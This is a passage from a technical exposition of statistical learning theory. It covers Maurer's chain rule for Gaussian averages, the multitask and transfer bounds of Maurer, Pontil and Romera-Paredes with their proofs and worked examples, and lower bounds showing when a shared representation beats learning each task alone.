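Maurer shows that when each of T tasks has its own head, L stays the same and Q grows by a factor of at most √T. For example, suppose there are two tasks with one example each and a single feature, which is either 1 on both inputs or −1 on both. Each head either keeps the feature or reverses its sign. The representations alone produce {(1,1), (−1,−1)}, and the heads add (1,−1) and (−1,1), so the Gaussian average rises from 1.13 to 1.60. In the chain rule, L = 1 and D(A) = 2√2. Q is 0.80 for one task and √2 × 0.80 = 1.13 for both. The last term alone equals the true value, 1.60, because the heads can produce all four points from either representation. Without the constants, the right-hand side is 1.13 + 3.19 + 1.60 = 5.92,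 nearly four times the true value.

The rule is more useful for showing how its terms grow. For example, Maurer bounds the error of a two-layer model whose layers both use Gaussian kernels, which compare inputs by a bell-shaped function of their distance. The part of the bound due to the heads is of order 1/√n and the part due to the shared layer is of order √(K/(nT)), so only the shared layer's part disappears as the number of tasks T grows.

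The rule's main weakness is its large constants. The proof treats the heads' best match to the noise as a random quantity that varies with a. It shows that this quantity rarely changes much between nearby vectors, then compares it with G(A) using generic chaining and Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem, two general but indirect tools for random processes. Both tools introduce large constants, which is why Maurer called his result preliminary. The rule is still used, and *A Gaussian Chain Rule Proof of the Banach Space Hanson Wright Bound* (2026) applies it to families of matrices.

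For a multilayer network, the rule applies again at each layer. The layers' complexities then add up, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the layers above it and by c₁ once for each of those layers. If c₁ were 5, it alone would multiply the complexity of the first layer of a ten-layer network by about two million. Maurer accepts that this rules out useful numerical predictions. However, for kernel machines stacked to any fixed depth, the Gaussian average still grows at order √(nT), provided that each layer is smooth.

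### Gaussian or Rademacher?

The 2016 bounds of Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes use Gaussian averages, though people often call them Rademacher bounds. Maurer and colleagues explain that they chose this "slightly more exotic" measure because Slepian's lemma and the chain rule had no Rademacher counterparts.

For a set of vectors with N ≥ 2 coordinates, the two averages satisfy

√(2/π) Rad(A) ≤ G(A) ≤ C √(ln N) Rad(A),

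where C is a universal constant. To see the left-hand inequality, write each normal variable as a random sign times its absolute value, which is √(2/π) on average. The four corners give equality: 0.80 × 2 = 1.60. Bartlett and Mendelson had a factor of ln N on the right. Chu and Raginsky give √(ln N) and note that it cannot be improved in general.

The logarithm appears when each function is nonzero on only one input. Suppose there are 12,000 inputs, and each function returns 1 or −1 on one of them and 0 on the rest. The best match to random signs is always 1, while the best match to normal noise is the largest of 12,000 absolute values, about 4 on average. A Gaussian bound for this class is therefore several times looser than a Rademacher bound.

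In May 2016, Maurer supplied part of what was missing. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, considers functions g with K outputs and fixed maps φᵢ from those K numbers to one number, each with Lipschitz constant at most L. He proves that

E sup Σᵢ εᵢ φᵢ(g(xᵢ)) ≤ √2 L E sup Σᵢₖ εᵢₖ gₖ(xᵢ),

with a separate random sign for every output on the right. The proof does not need Slepian's lemma. The inequality covers the step in the transfer setting where each source task gives a representation a single score, namely the lowest training error that any head achieves with it. That score depends on all Kn feature values of the task, and it changes by at most L/√n times the change in those values. Maurer also shows that a tempting simpler version, which uses the length of the vector Σ εᵢg(xᵢ) on the right, is false.

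The sum over K outputs can make the inequality loose. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, improve it for maps that change by no more than a constant times the largest change in any single output. Bounding Maurer's sum one output at a time gives K times the complexity of the worst output, and Foster and Rakhlin reduce that factor to √K, up to logarithmic factors.

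Vector contraction still requires the maps φᵢ to be fixed, so it does not replace the chain rule in the multitask setting, where the learner chooses T heads along with h. In 2023, Chu and Raginsky proved a chain rule for Rademacher complexity that largely covers this case. It has the same three kinds of term as the earlier chain rule, but it measures the diameter and the heads' complexity on an auxiliary set instead of on A. The proof uses a theorem by Bednorz and Latała that settled a conjecture of Talagrand's, and it again leaves the constants unspecified.

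How much a Rademacher bound improves on a Gaussian one depends on the class of representations. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, use a Rademacher bound and report an improvement by a logarithmic factor, which they derive from the general relation between the two averages. For linear representations there is no logarithmic factor to remove, because the calculation that gives K√(nT) uses only that the noise variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, which is also true of random signs.

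## What did Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes prove?

Maurer and colleagues proved two upper bounds on the excess risk of a learner that solves the joint problem. Theorem 1 covers the multitask setting and Theorem 2 the transfer setting. Each bound is the sum of three terms, one for the error in learning the representation, one for the error in learning a head, and one for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

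### Assumptions

Both theorems assume that:

- the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the prediction does;
- every head has a Lipschitz constant of at most L;
- the n examples of each task are independent draws from that task, and the samples of different tasks are independent of each other;
- the learner finds an exact solution of the joint problem;
- every head maps 0 to 0, and 𝓗 includes the representation that is 0 everywhere.

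The last assumption only keeps the formulas short. Rescaling handles losses with another range or slope, but not a loss that jumps, such as one that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For classification, Maurer and colleagues therefore use a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the prediction becomes more clearly correct. The negative log-probability used in behaviour cloning has no upper limit, so the theorems apply only to a capped version of it.

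Theorem 1 holds for any set of tasks, including tasks an engineer picks by hand. Theorem 2 assumes that the source tasks and the new task are independent draws from one environment η. It also assumes that the new task has as many examples as each source task (m = n).

Neither theorem assumes that one representation suits every task. If the best shared representation has an average loss of 0.3 and the bound on the excess loss is 0.05, the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.35.

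### Theorem 1: performance on the source tasks

Let R_avg(h, f₁, …, f_T) be the expected loss averaged over the T source tasks, and R*_avg its lowest possible value. The learner's solution is ĥ with heads f̂₁, …, f̂_T. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the source data,

R_avg(ĥ, f̂₁, …, f̂_T) − R*_avg ≤ c₁ L G(𝓗(X)) / (nT) + c₂ Q sup ‖h(X)‖ / (n√T) + √(8 ln(4/δ) / (nT)).

X is the set of all nT source inputs, and h(X) is the vector of KnT feature values that h produces on them. ‖h(X)‖ is the Euclidean norm of that vector, and the sup is over all h in 𝓗. G(𝓗(X)) is the Gaussian average of the representations, and Q is the chain rule's measure of how rich 𝓕 is. The universal constants c₁ and c₂ include the chain rule's constants, which are large and unspecified.

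**The representation term**, c₁ L G(𝓗(X)) / (nT), is the part of the bound that comes from learning h. When G(𝓗(X)) grows like √(nT), this term is of order 1/√(nT), so it goes to zero as T grows, even if n stays small.

**The head term**, c₂ Q sup ‖h(X)‖ / (n√T), is the part of the bound that comes from learning the heads. If every input's feature vector has length at most b, then ‖h(X)‖ is at most b√(nT), so the term is at most c₂ Q b/√n, which does not depend on T.

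Maurer and colleagues point out that the head term can be much smaller when features are specific, that is, when each is close to zero except on a few inputs. If 100 features all equal 1 on every input, each feature vector has length 10. If each feature instead equals 1 on only 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the typical length (the root mean square) is 1, and the head term is a tenth as large. Because of the sup, the typical length has to be small for every representation in 𝓗, including those the learner rejects.

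**The confidence term**, √(8 ln(4/δ) / (nT)), covers the chance that the source data are unrepresentative. It is usually tiny.

### Theorem 2: performance on a new task

Let R_η(h) be the transfer risk of h, and R*_η the risk of the best h for the environment with the best head for each task. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the source tasks and their data,

R_η(ĥ) − R*_η ≤ √(2π) L G(𝓗(X)) / (T√n) + √(2π) Q′ sup √(E‖h(x)‖² / n) + √(8 ln(4/δ) / T).

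The x in the head term is a single random input, drawn by sampling a task from η and then an input from that task. Q′ has the same role as Q, and the two are equal for linear heads. The bound no longer has unspecified constants, and √(2π) is about 2.5.

| Term | Theorem 1 (source tasks) | Theorem 2 (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the representation | 1/√(nT) | 1/√T |
| Learning a head | 1/√n | 1/√n |
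| Confidence | 1/√(nT) | 1/√T |

These are the usual orders of magnitude, for bounded features and a Gaussian average of order √(nT).

The expectation E‖h(x)‖² depends on the unknown environment, so nobody can calculate the head term from data alone. A second version of Theorem 2 replaces that term with

√(2π) Q′ (1/T) Σₜ sup ‖h(Xₜ)‖ / n,

where Xₜ is the list of inputs observed for source task t. In exchange, the confidence term rises to 5√(ln(8/δ)/T), roughly double. Maurer and colleagues admit that one step in the proof of this version is very crude and that a more complicated expression would do better.

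In both theorems, the scale of the features is arbitrary. Doubling every feature and halving the slope of every head leaves the predictions unchanged. It also leaves the bounds unchanged, because it halves L and Q.

### A worked case

Suppose that 𝓗 is finite with ln|𝓗| = 100, which allows about 10⁴³ representations. Let every feature vector have length at most 1, and let L = Q′ = 1. There are T = 10⁶ source tasks with n = 10⁴ examples each, and δ = 0.05. By Massart's lemma, G(𝓗(X)) is at most √(nT) × √200, or about 14.1√(nT). The three terms of Theorem 2 are then

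- representation: 2.51 × 14.1/√T = 35.4/1,000 ≈ 0.035;
- head: 2.51/√n ≈ 0.025;
- confidence: √(8 ln 80/T) ≈ 0.006.

The learner's expected loss on a new task is therefore within about 0.066 of the best possible. If the learner had to learn h from the 10⁴ examples of a single task, the same calculation with n in place of T would give 35.4/100, or about 0.35, for the representation alone.

The improvement is tenfold because T is 100 times n. With 10,000 source tasks the representation term would also be 0.35. With the 300 tasks of the kitchen simulation it would be about 2, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. The confidence term alone would be 0.34 with 300 tasks. Theorem 1, which covers performance on the source tasks themselves, requires far fewer tasks. With 300 tasks and 10⁴ examples each, its representation term is 0.008 times the unknown c₁.

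For a finite class, Theorem 2 requires somewhat more tasks than the simple union-bound argument. It improves on that argument for classes whose Gaussian average is much smaller than their size suggests. For linear representations with K = 10 and inputs of length 1, G(𝓗(X)) is at most 10√(nT). When L = 1, about 63,000 source tasks then bring the representation term down to 0.1, whereas counting 8-bit weights gave a requirement of 11 million. Steeper heads raise the requirement in proportion to L².

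### Proof of Theorem 2

The proof reduces each source task to a single number. For a representation h and a sample Z of n examples from one task, let

s(h, Z) = min over f in 𝓕 of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

This score is the lowest training error that any head achieves on top of h, so solving the joint problem means choosing the h with the lowest average score on the source samples Z₁, …, Z_T.

A low average score does not guarantee a low transfer risk, for two reasons. The source tasks may be easier for h than future tasks will be, and a head's training error may be lower than its true error. The proof separates these two effects by inserting E s(h, Z), the expected score on a random new task:

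R_η(h) − (1/T) Σₜ s(h, Zₜ) = [E s(h, Z) − (1/T) Σₜ s(h, Zₜ)] + [R_η(h) − E s(h, Z)].

#### Predicting the training error on a future task

The difference E s(h, Z) − (1/T) Σₜ s(h, Zₜ) compares an expected value with an average over T independent samples. Each sample arises in the same way, by drawing a task from η and then n examples from the task. We can therefore use the standard bound for Gaussian averages with a whole task in the role of one example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is, for every h at once, at most

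(√(2π)/T) G(S) + √(9 ln(2/δ) / (2T)),

where S contains the vector of scores (s(h, Z₁), …, s(h, Z_T)) for each h in 𝓗. The factor √(2π) is the 2 from symmetrisation times the √(π/2) that it costs to replace random signs with normal noise.

It remains to bound G(S) by the Gaussian average of the features. Suppose we replace h by h′. For any fixed head, the loss on example i changes by at most L‖h(xᵢ) − h′(xᵢ)‖. The minimum over heads cannot change by more than the largest change for a single head, so

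|s(h, Z) − s(h′, Z)| ≤ (L/n) Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − h′(xᵢ)‖ ≤ (L/√n) √(Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − h′(xᵢ)‖²),

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Now define two families of normal random variables with one member for each h:

Ω_h = Σₜ γₜ s(h, Zₜ) and Ξ_h = (L/√n) Σ γₖₜᵢ hₖ(xₜᵢ).

Squaring the inequality for the scores and summing over tasks shows that the variance of Ω_h − Ω_h′ is at most that of Ξ_h − Ξ_h′. Slepian's lemma then gives G(S) ≤ (L/√n) G(𝓗(X)), and multiplying by √(2π)/T gives the representation term.

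Slepian's original result requires the two families to have equal variances, which Ω_h and Ξ_h need not have. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) explains that this requirement is unnecessary when comparing only the expected values of the two maxima, which is all this proof needs. *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* gives a short, self-contained proof of that version. The inequality contains no constant, so the constants in Theorem 2 stay small.

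#### Predicting the true error from the training error

The difference R_η(h) − E s(h, Z) is the expected amount by which a fitted head does worse on fresh examples than on its own training sample. Fix h and a task. The fitted head depends on the sample, so we replace its gap by the largest gap over all heads in 𝓕. Symmetrisation bounds the expected value of this largest gap, and the contraction lemma removes the loss function. What remains is

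(√(2π)/n) E G(𝓕(h(Z))) ≤ (√(2π)/n) Q′ E‖h(Z)‖,

where h(Z) is the list of features for the n inputs in Z. An average never exceeds the root mean square, so E‖h(Z)‖ is at most √(n E‖h(x)‖²). Substituting this and taking the worst h in 𝓗 gives the head term.

This step is easy because the new task's data played no part in choosing ĥ. The proof only needs a bound over the heads f for each fixed h, and it doesn't have to cover a learner that chooses h and f together to fit the same noise.

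#### From the gap to the excess risk

Let h* be the best representation for the environment. The excess risk R_η(ĥ) − R*_η is the sum of four differences:

- R_η(ĥ) minus the average score of ĥ on the source tasks. The two preceding steps bound this.
- The average score of ĥ minus the average score of h*. This is at most 0, because ĥ has the lowest average score of all.
- The average score of h* minus its expected score. The data did not influence h*, so Hoeffding's inequality for T independent numbers gives at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2T)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
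- The expected score of h* minus R*_η. This is at most 0. On any sample, the fitted head has a training error no higher than that of the truly best head, whose expected training error equals its true risk.

The bound on the gap must also hold with probability 1 − δ/2, so its allowance for bad luck becomes √(9 ln(4/δ) / (2T)). Adding the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality gives a total of at most √(8 ln(4/δ) / T), which is the confidence term.

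#### Inexact training and smaller samples

The proof uses exact minimisation only to compare the scores of ĥ and h*. If training stops at an average loss 0.02 above the minimum, the bound rises by 0.02. For a neural network, we usually don't know how far above the minimum training stopped. But the bound on the gap holds for every h, however the learner found it. It limits the transfer risk to the average training error on the source tasks, which anyone can measure, plus the representation term, the head term and an allowance for unlucky samples. Maurer and colleagues also prove the corresponding statement for the multitask setting, and recommend it for non-convex problems.

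They state Theorem 2 only for m = n, but a small addition to the proof covers a new task with fewer examples. The lowest training error on n examples is at least the average of the lowest training errors on all subsets of size m, because each subset can have its own head. So the expected lowest training error on m examples is no higher than on n, and the theorem holds for m ≤ n with m in place of n in the head term. In the worked case, cutting the new task's data from 10,000 examples to 100 raises the head term from 0.025 to 0.25 and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

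### Why Theorem 1 needs the chain rule

In the multitask setting, the same data determine the representation and the heads. A representation and a set of heads could jointly fit the noise in the source data, so the proof has to rule this out for all combinations at once. The relevant set now contains one vector of nT losses for every choice of representation h and heads f₁, …, f_T. The contraction lemma removes the loss function and leaves the predictions fₜ(h(xₜᵢ)).

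Slepian's lemma alone cannot bound the Gaussian average of these predictions by that of the features. If we change a head and keep h, the predictions move while the features stay put, so the variance condition fails. The chain rule of Maurer handles the extra freedom and bounds the Gaussian average of the predictions by

c₁′ L G(𝓗(X)) + c₂′ D √T Q,

where D is the largest distance between the feature lists of two representations, and is at most 2 sup ‖h(X)‖. Multiplying by √(2π)/(nT) gives the representation term and the head term of Theorem 1.

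The rest of the argument is similar to the previous one. The learned combination's average training loss is no higher than the best combination's, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the nT losses, bounds how far the best combination's average training loss is likely to exceed its expected loss.

For a small finite 𝓕, Maurer notes, a union bound can take the place of the chain rule. This would avoid the large constants.

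### Why a new task makes the number of source tasks matter more

The representation term is of order 1/√(nT) in Theorem 1 and 1/√T in Theorem 2. Maurer and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme environment in which each task consists of a single input-output pair. All n examples of a task are then identical, so the extra ones add no information. Learning a representation for this environment is like learning one ordinary task from T examples, whatever the value of n.

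If all n inputs of each task t are the same xₜ, the representation term reduces exactly to the standard bound for a single task with T examples. For each task and feature, the n noise variables add up to one normal variable with √n times the standard deviation of each. G(𝓗(X)) is therefore √n times the Gaussian average on the T distinct inputs, and this √n cancels the one in the term's denominator.

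The same environment poses no difficulty in the multitask setting. The learner has to perform only the T tasks it has seen, and one example is enough to learn everything about each. Its training loss equals its true risk, so its excess risk is zero even with n = 1. Theorem 1 covers only these source tasks, so the only uncertainty comes from seeing part of each one.

The comparison with an ordinary task is exact when 𝓕 contains only one head. With a flexible 𝓕, a head could fit a single point on top of almost any representation, so there would be little left to learn. The one-head case still shows that no proof can improve on 1/√T for all environments and classes. Later results with faster rates add conditions on how the tasks are related.

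### The same decomposition for dynamical systems

Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, apply the multitask argument to systems that change randomly over time. Each task is one system, and each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the system's present state and y is its state a moment later. They aim to learn the system's conditional mean operator, which turns any function of the later state into its expected value given the present state. This operator shows, for instance, how long a system tends to stay in one region before moving to another.

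Their model has two shared representations, Φ for the present state and Ψ for the later one, each with K features computed by a neural network. The head for task t is a K × K matrix Mₜ that links them through Φ(x)ᵀMₜΨ(y). Chemlal and colleagues prove that the squared error of the operators, averaged over tasks, exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order

(C_Φ + C_Ψ)/√(nT) + √(K/n),

plus a confidence term of order 1/√(nT) and whatever error remains from inexact training. C_Φ and C_Ψ measure the complexity of the two networks. The formula leaves out a multiplier that depends on K and on the permitted size of the features and matrices. As in Theorem 1, all nT examples share the cost of the representations, and each task pays for its own matrix. With 750 source systems, sharing divides the networks' part of the bound by √750, or about 27.

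The proof uses the 2016 chain-rule bound, but not directly, because the loss compares each present state with the later states of all the other examples. Its terms therefore share examples and are not independent. To solve this, Chemlal and colleagues divide the n examples into n/2 separate pairs, which are independent, and average over all the ways to pair them.

One of their experiments simulates a particle moving randomly in a landscape with three wells. They learned the features from 750 landscapes, froze them, and fitted only a matrix to each of 150 new landscapes. With 5,000 observations of a new landscape, the average error was 0.261, compared with 0.297 for a network trained on that landscape alone. With 80,000 observations, the errors were 0.075 and 0.115. Sharing the features cut the data needed to reach the same error by about half. The error was 0.140 with 20,000 observations,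 while the separately trained network needed 40,000 to reach 0.138.

In another experiment, they learned features from 320 simulated plasmas and used the fitted operators to estimate two physical parameters of 80 others. From full recordings of 4,093 frames, the estimates explained 99% of the variation in one parameter and 93% in the other. From 256 frames, the figures were 94% and 23%. A network of the same design, trained on the pooled source data without a separate matrix for each plasma, explained 92% and 70% from full recordings.

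The bound assumes independent examples, but successive states of one particle or plasma are not independent, so it does not strictly cover either experiment. Chemlal and colleagues also prove a transfer guarantee that improves with nT instead of T alone. It requires every task, including the new one, to fit the shared features exactly, and the source tasks to use all of those features. Even then, it shows only that a good matrix exists for the new task, and does not account for the error of estimating that matrix from few observations. In their tests on synthetic distributions, with 50 to 400 observations per new task, the method did less well on some families when observations were fewest. Chemlal and colleagues attribute this to the estimation step, which inverts matrices computed from the new task's data.

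## When does sharing beat learning each task alone?

The general bounds show how the error of a learner with a shared representation falls as T and n grow, but not whether learning each task alone would have done worse. Maurer and colleagues study this question for linear features, first by comparing two upper bounds and then, in one special case, with a proof.

### The bounds for linear features

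Each feature is now the inner product ⟨dₖ, x⟩ of the input with one of K perpendicular unit vectors. Each head is a weighted sum of the K features, with a weight vector of length at most B. As before, applying a nonlinear function to the features introduces only a factor of its Lipschitz constant.

The bounds depend on the inputs through their covariance matrix, C = E[xxᵀ]. For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the average of ⟨v, x⟩², which measures how far the inputs extend in the direction v. Two numbers summarise the matrix:

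- The trace ‖C‖₁ is the average squared length of an input, which adds up all directions.
- The operator norm ‖C‖_∞ is the average of ⟨v, x⟩² in the single direction where it is largest.

Let Ĉ be the same matrix computed from the nT source inputs. The earlier bound on the Gaussian average of linear maps gives G(𝓗(X)) ≤ K√(nT‖Ĉ‖₁). The average square of any one feature is at most ‖Ĉ‖_∞, so the K features satisfy ‖h(X)‖² ≤ K·nT·‖Ĉ‖_∞. Lemma 3 consists of these two inequalities and the bound of B on each of L, Q and Q′.

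Substituting them into the general theorems gives Theorem 4, for the source tasks:

excess risk ≤ c₁BK√(‖Ĉ‖₁/(nT)) + c₂B√(K‖Ĉ‖_∞/n) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(nT)),

and Theorem 5, for a new task:

excess risk ≤ √(2π) B [ K√(‖Ĉ‖₁/T) + √(K‖C‖_∞/n) ] + √(8 ln(4/δ)/T).

The trace appears in the representation term because the learner has to search all directions for the right K. The operator norm appears in the head term because a head receives only K directions, and the data's variance along each is at most ‖C‖_∞.

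### Effective dimension

The ratio ‖C‖₁/‖C‖_∞ is the effective dimension of the inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the trace ‖C‖₁ is 1, each direction carries 1/d of it, and the effective dimension is d. If one direction carries half of the squared length, the effective dimension is 2, even if the other half is spread over a million directions.

The definition of C does not subtract the mean, which matters for camera images. If the average picture accounts for 80% of the squared length of every image, the effective dimension is at most 1.25, however varied the images look. Subtracting the average picture first removes this effect.

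For a task learned alone, the standard bound is of order B√(‖C‖₁/n). With very many source tasks, only the head term of the shared bound remains, which is of order B√(K‖C‖_∞/n). Dividing the second by the first gives

√(K / effective dimension),

or √(K/d) for inputs spread evenly over the sphere. With K = 10 and d = 1,000 the ratio is 0.1. Since both bounds fall like 1/√n, a tenfold smaller bound corresponds to a hundredfold saving in examples. When the effective dimension is close to K, the ratio is close to 1.

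B has to grow with d, so the factor √(K/d) does not mean that a higher dimension makes the new task easier. On the unit sphere, the inner product of x with a fixed unit vector is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for d = 100,000. A head needs weights of length about √d to turn such small numbers into predictions of size 1. Setting B = √d changes the bound for learning alone to √(d/n) and the shared head term to √(K/n), so only the bound for learning alone grows with d.

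The representation term also depends on the dimension d, becoming K√(d/T). Maurer and colleagues therefore recommend that the number of source tasks, T, be much larger than K²d. With K = 10 and d = 1,000, that means many more than 100,000 source tasks.

### A competing bound without explicit features

In *Excess risk bounds for multitask learning with trace norm regularization*, Maurer and Pontil (2012) analyse a method that stacks the weight vectors of all T tasks into one T × d matrix and limits its trace norm, the sum of its singular values. This limit favours matrices whose rows lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. The method does not construct K features, and efficient algorithms exist for it.

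If every weight vector has length at most B and all of them lie in one K-dimensional subspace, the trace norm is at most B√(KT). With that limit, and inputs of length at most 1, the excess risk on the source tasks is at most

2B√(K‖Ĉ‖_∞/n) + 2B√(2K(ln(nT) + 1)/(nT)) + √(8 ln(3/δ)/(nT)).

The head term of the trace-norm bound has the same form as in Theorem 4. The representation term contains √(K ln(nT)) where Theorem 4 has K, so if we ignore constants, Theorem 4 is better only when K is below ln(nT). For 300 tasks with 10,000 examples each, ln(nT) is about 15, so the trace-norm bound would be better with 50 features. Its constants are also small and known, unlike those in Theorem 4, but its proof technique does not work for nonlinear features.

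Maurer and Pontil also give a case where their method doesn't help. If all inputs lie on a single line, their bound is always worse than the standard bound for learning each task alone.

### A lower bound for learning alone

The ratio √(K/d) compares two upper bounds, so it proves nothing about the errors themselves. The true error of learning each task alone could be far below its bound. To prove that sharing helps, one needs an upper bound on the error with sharing that is smaller than a lower bound on the error without it.

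Most lower bounds are unsuitable for this purpose because they show that every algorithm fails on some target, and the targets in a given environment may all be easier than that one. Maurer and Pontil (2008), in *A Uniform Lower Error Bound for Half-Space Learning*, prove a bound that applies to every target. They argue that such a bound is needed to justify the effort of acquiring domain knowledge.

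The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each task has a unit vector u, and the label of x is the sign of ⟨u, x⟩, with no noise, so the task is to learn which half of the sphere is positive. The error of a learned unit vector û is the angle between u and û divided by 180 degrees.

The bound covers orthogonally equivariant algorithms. If we rotate or reflect all the training inputs and keep the labels unchanged, the output of such an algorithm rotates or reflects in the same way, so f(Vx, y) = V f(x, y) for every orthogonal matrix V. Any method that does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes has this property.

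Theorem 7 of Maurer and colleagues restates the result. For n < d and any target u fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training inputs,

error ≥ (1/π) [ √((d − n)/d) − √(ln(1/δ)/d) ].

The target has to be fixed in advance because a learner that fits its data would be exactly right if the target happened to match its answer.

A short geometric argument shows where the main term comes from:

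1. The n training inputs span an n-dimensional subspace. Let V be the reflection that leaves this subspace alone and reverses every direction perpendicular to it.
2. V does not change the training data, so the algorithm must return the same û as before. By equivariance, it must also return Vû. Hence û = Vû, which means that û lies in the span of the inputs.
3. A random n-dimensional subspace captures only about n/d of the squared length of u. The cosine of the angle between u and û is therefore at most about √(n/d), and its sine is at least about √((d − n)/d).
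4. An angle is never smaller than its sine, so the error is at least about (1/π)√((d − n)/d).

With 20,000 examples in 100,000 dimensions, the data leave 80% of the squared length of u undetermined.

### The upper bound for sharing

Now suppose the vectors u of all tasks lie in one unknown K-dimensional subspace. The projection onto that subspace is then a perfect representation. Maurer and colleagues apply Theorem 5 with their straight-line loss for classification. This loss is never below the classification error, so any upper bound on the loss also bounds the error.

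Inputs close to the boundary between the halves still incur some loss, and steeper heads reduce it. With B = √d/(2ε), the best heads have an expected loss of at most ε. But B also multiplies the error terms of Theorem 5. Inserting ‖C‖₁ = 1 and ‖C‖_∞ = 1/d gives

error on a new task ≤ ε + a/(2ε) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/T), where a = √(2π) [ K√(d/T) + √(K/n) ].

The sum ε + a/(2ε) is smallest at ε = √(a/2), where it equals √(2a). Maurer and colleagues print √a, which is too small by a factor of √2.

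The mistake matters because the margin between the bounds is narrow. Take d = 10⁵, K = 2, T = 10¹¹, n = 2 × 10⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁴. The lower bound for learning alone is

(√0.8 − √(9.21/10⁵))/π = (0.894 − 0.010)/π ≈ 0.28.

For sharing, a = 2.507 × (0.002 + 0.010) ≈ 0.030. The printed formula gives an error of at most 0.17, and the correct one gives 0.25. The confidence term is only 0.00003. With the correct formula, sharing still has the lower error bound, but by about 0.04 instead of 0.11.

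| Source tasks | Upper bound as printed | Corrected upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The corrected bound drops below 0.28 at about 12 billion source tasks, and the printed one at fewer than a billion. With 10¹¹ tasks, the corrected bound proves a benefit from sharing for n between about 7,500 and 60,000. The head term is too large with fewer examples, and the lower bound for learning alone is too small with more.

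The lower bound of 0.28 understates the error of learning alone because it replaces the angle with its sine. In this example the angle is at least about 63 degrees, so the true error is at least 0.35, which strengthens the case for sharing.

The upper bound is much looser. Even with unlimited source tasks it is 2.24 (K/n)^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples of the new task. The new task is much easier once the learner knows the right plane. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) shows that for K = 2, with probability at least 1 − δ, any half-space through the origin that classifies all n training examples correctly has error at most ln(2/δ)/n. In the example this is 0.0005, about 450 times smaller than 0.22.

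Their proof is short. In a plane, an angle determines a half-space through the origin. As the half-space turns away from the target in one direction, the two disagree on a growing pair of opposite wedges. For a half-space with an error above ε to fit the data, the sample must miss a wedge pair of probability at least ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Counting both directions, the total probability is at most 2e^(−nε), and setting this bound equal to δ gives the result.

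A learned plane is only approximately right, so 0.0005 is not a guarantee for sharing. But it shows that most of the 0.25 comes from the proof method, which uses a general-purpose loss and 1/√n rates, rather than from the difficulty of the problem.

### Learners that the lower bound leaves out

Maurer and colleagues list all kernel methods as equivariant and name the Lasso as an exception. The Lasso limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zero weights, and whether a weight is zero depends on the choice of axes.

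Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, gives a longer list of algorithms with nearly the same property. Support vector machines with the usual kernels, the perceptron and neural networks trained by backpropagation from symmetric random weights have it, but naive Bayes and decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time do not. In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples, a single input feature determined the chance of each label. As the number of irrelevant features grew to 1,000, the error of logistic regression approached 0.5 with a limit on squared weights but stayed low with a limit on absolute weights.

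The advantage remains when there are more examples (n) than dimensions (d). *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies targets with only s nonzero weights and labels drawn at random from the target's probabilities. Even when n > d, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n. Ordinary gradient descent achieves order s ln(d)/n when each weight is written as a product of two parameters and those parameters are trained.

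A network's architecture can also reduce the number of examples a task needs. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) considers labels that depend on whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. An equivariant algorithm must be able to learn every rotated version of this task, and the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the dimension. For a two-layer convolutional network, the number does not grow with the dimension. So the half-space example does not prove that sharing beats a convolutional network trained on one robot task alone.

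The exclusion matters little in the half-space example. The shared subspace can point in any direction, and if nothing is known about that direction, the axes carry no information. Maurer and colleagues say that only equivariant algorithms make sense in such a symmetric problem. When there is good reason to expect sparse targets, however, an algorithm that learns one task alone can already use some of the knowledge that sharing would have to provide.

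### Half-spaces with arbitrary inputs

*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) avoids restricting the algorithm by considering the worst possible input distribution. It measures complexity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, reaching an average excess error of ε requires a total number of source examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε².

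For T half-spaces on top of K shared linear features, they find that the VC dimension is

- exactly T(d + 1) if T ≤ K, the same as for T unrelated half-spaces;
- of order dK + KT if T > K.

Sharing therefore saves no examples until there are more tasks than features, as expected from the count of weights. Beyond that point, each task needs on the order of (dK/T + K)/ε² examples. With d = 10⁵, K = 2 and T = 200 tasks, dK/T + K is 1,002, compared with about 100,000 for a task learned alone. So, ignoring constant factors, 200 source tasks can be enough to greatly reduce the number of examples each of them needs in the worst case over input distributions.

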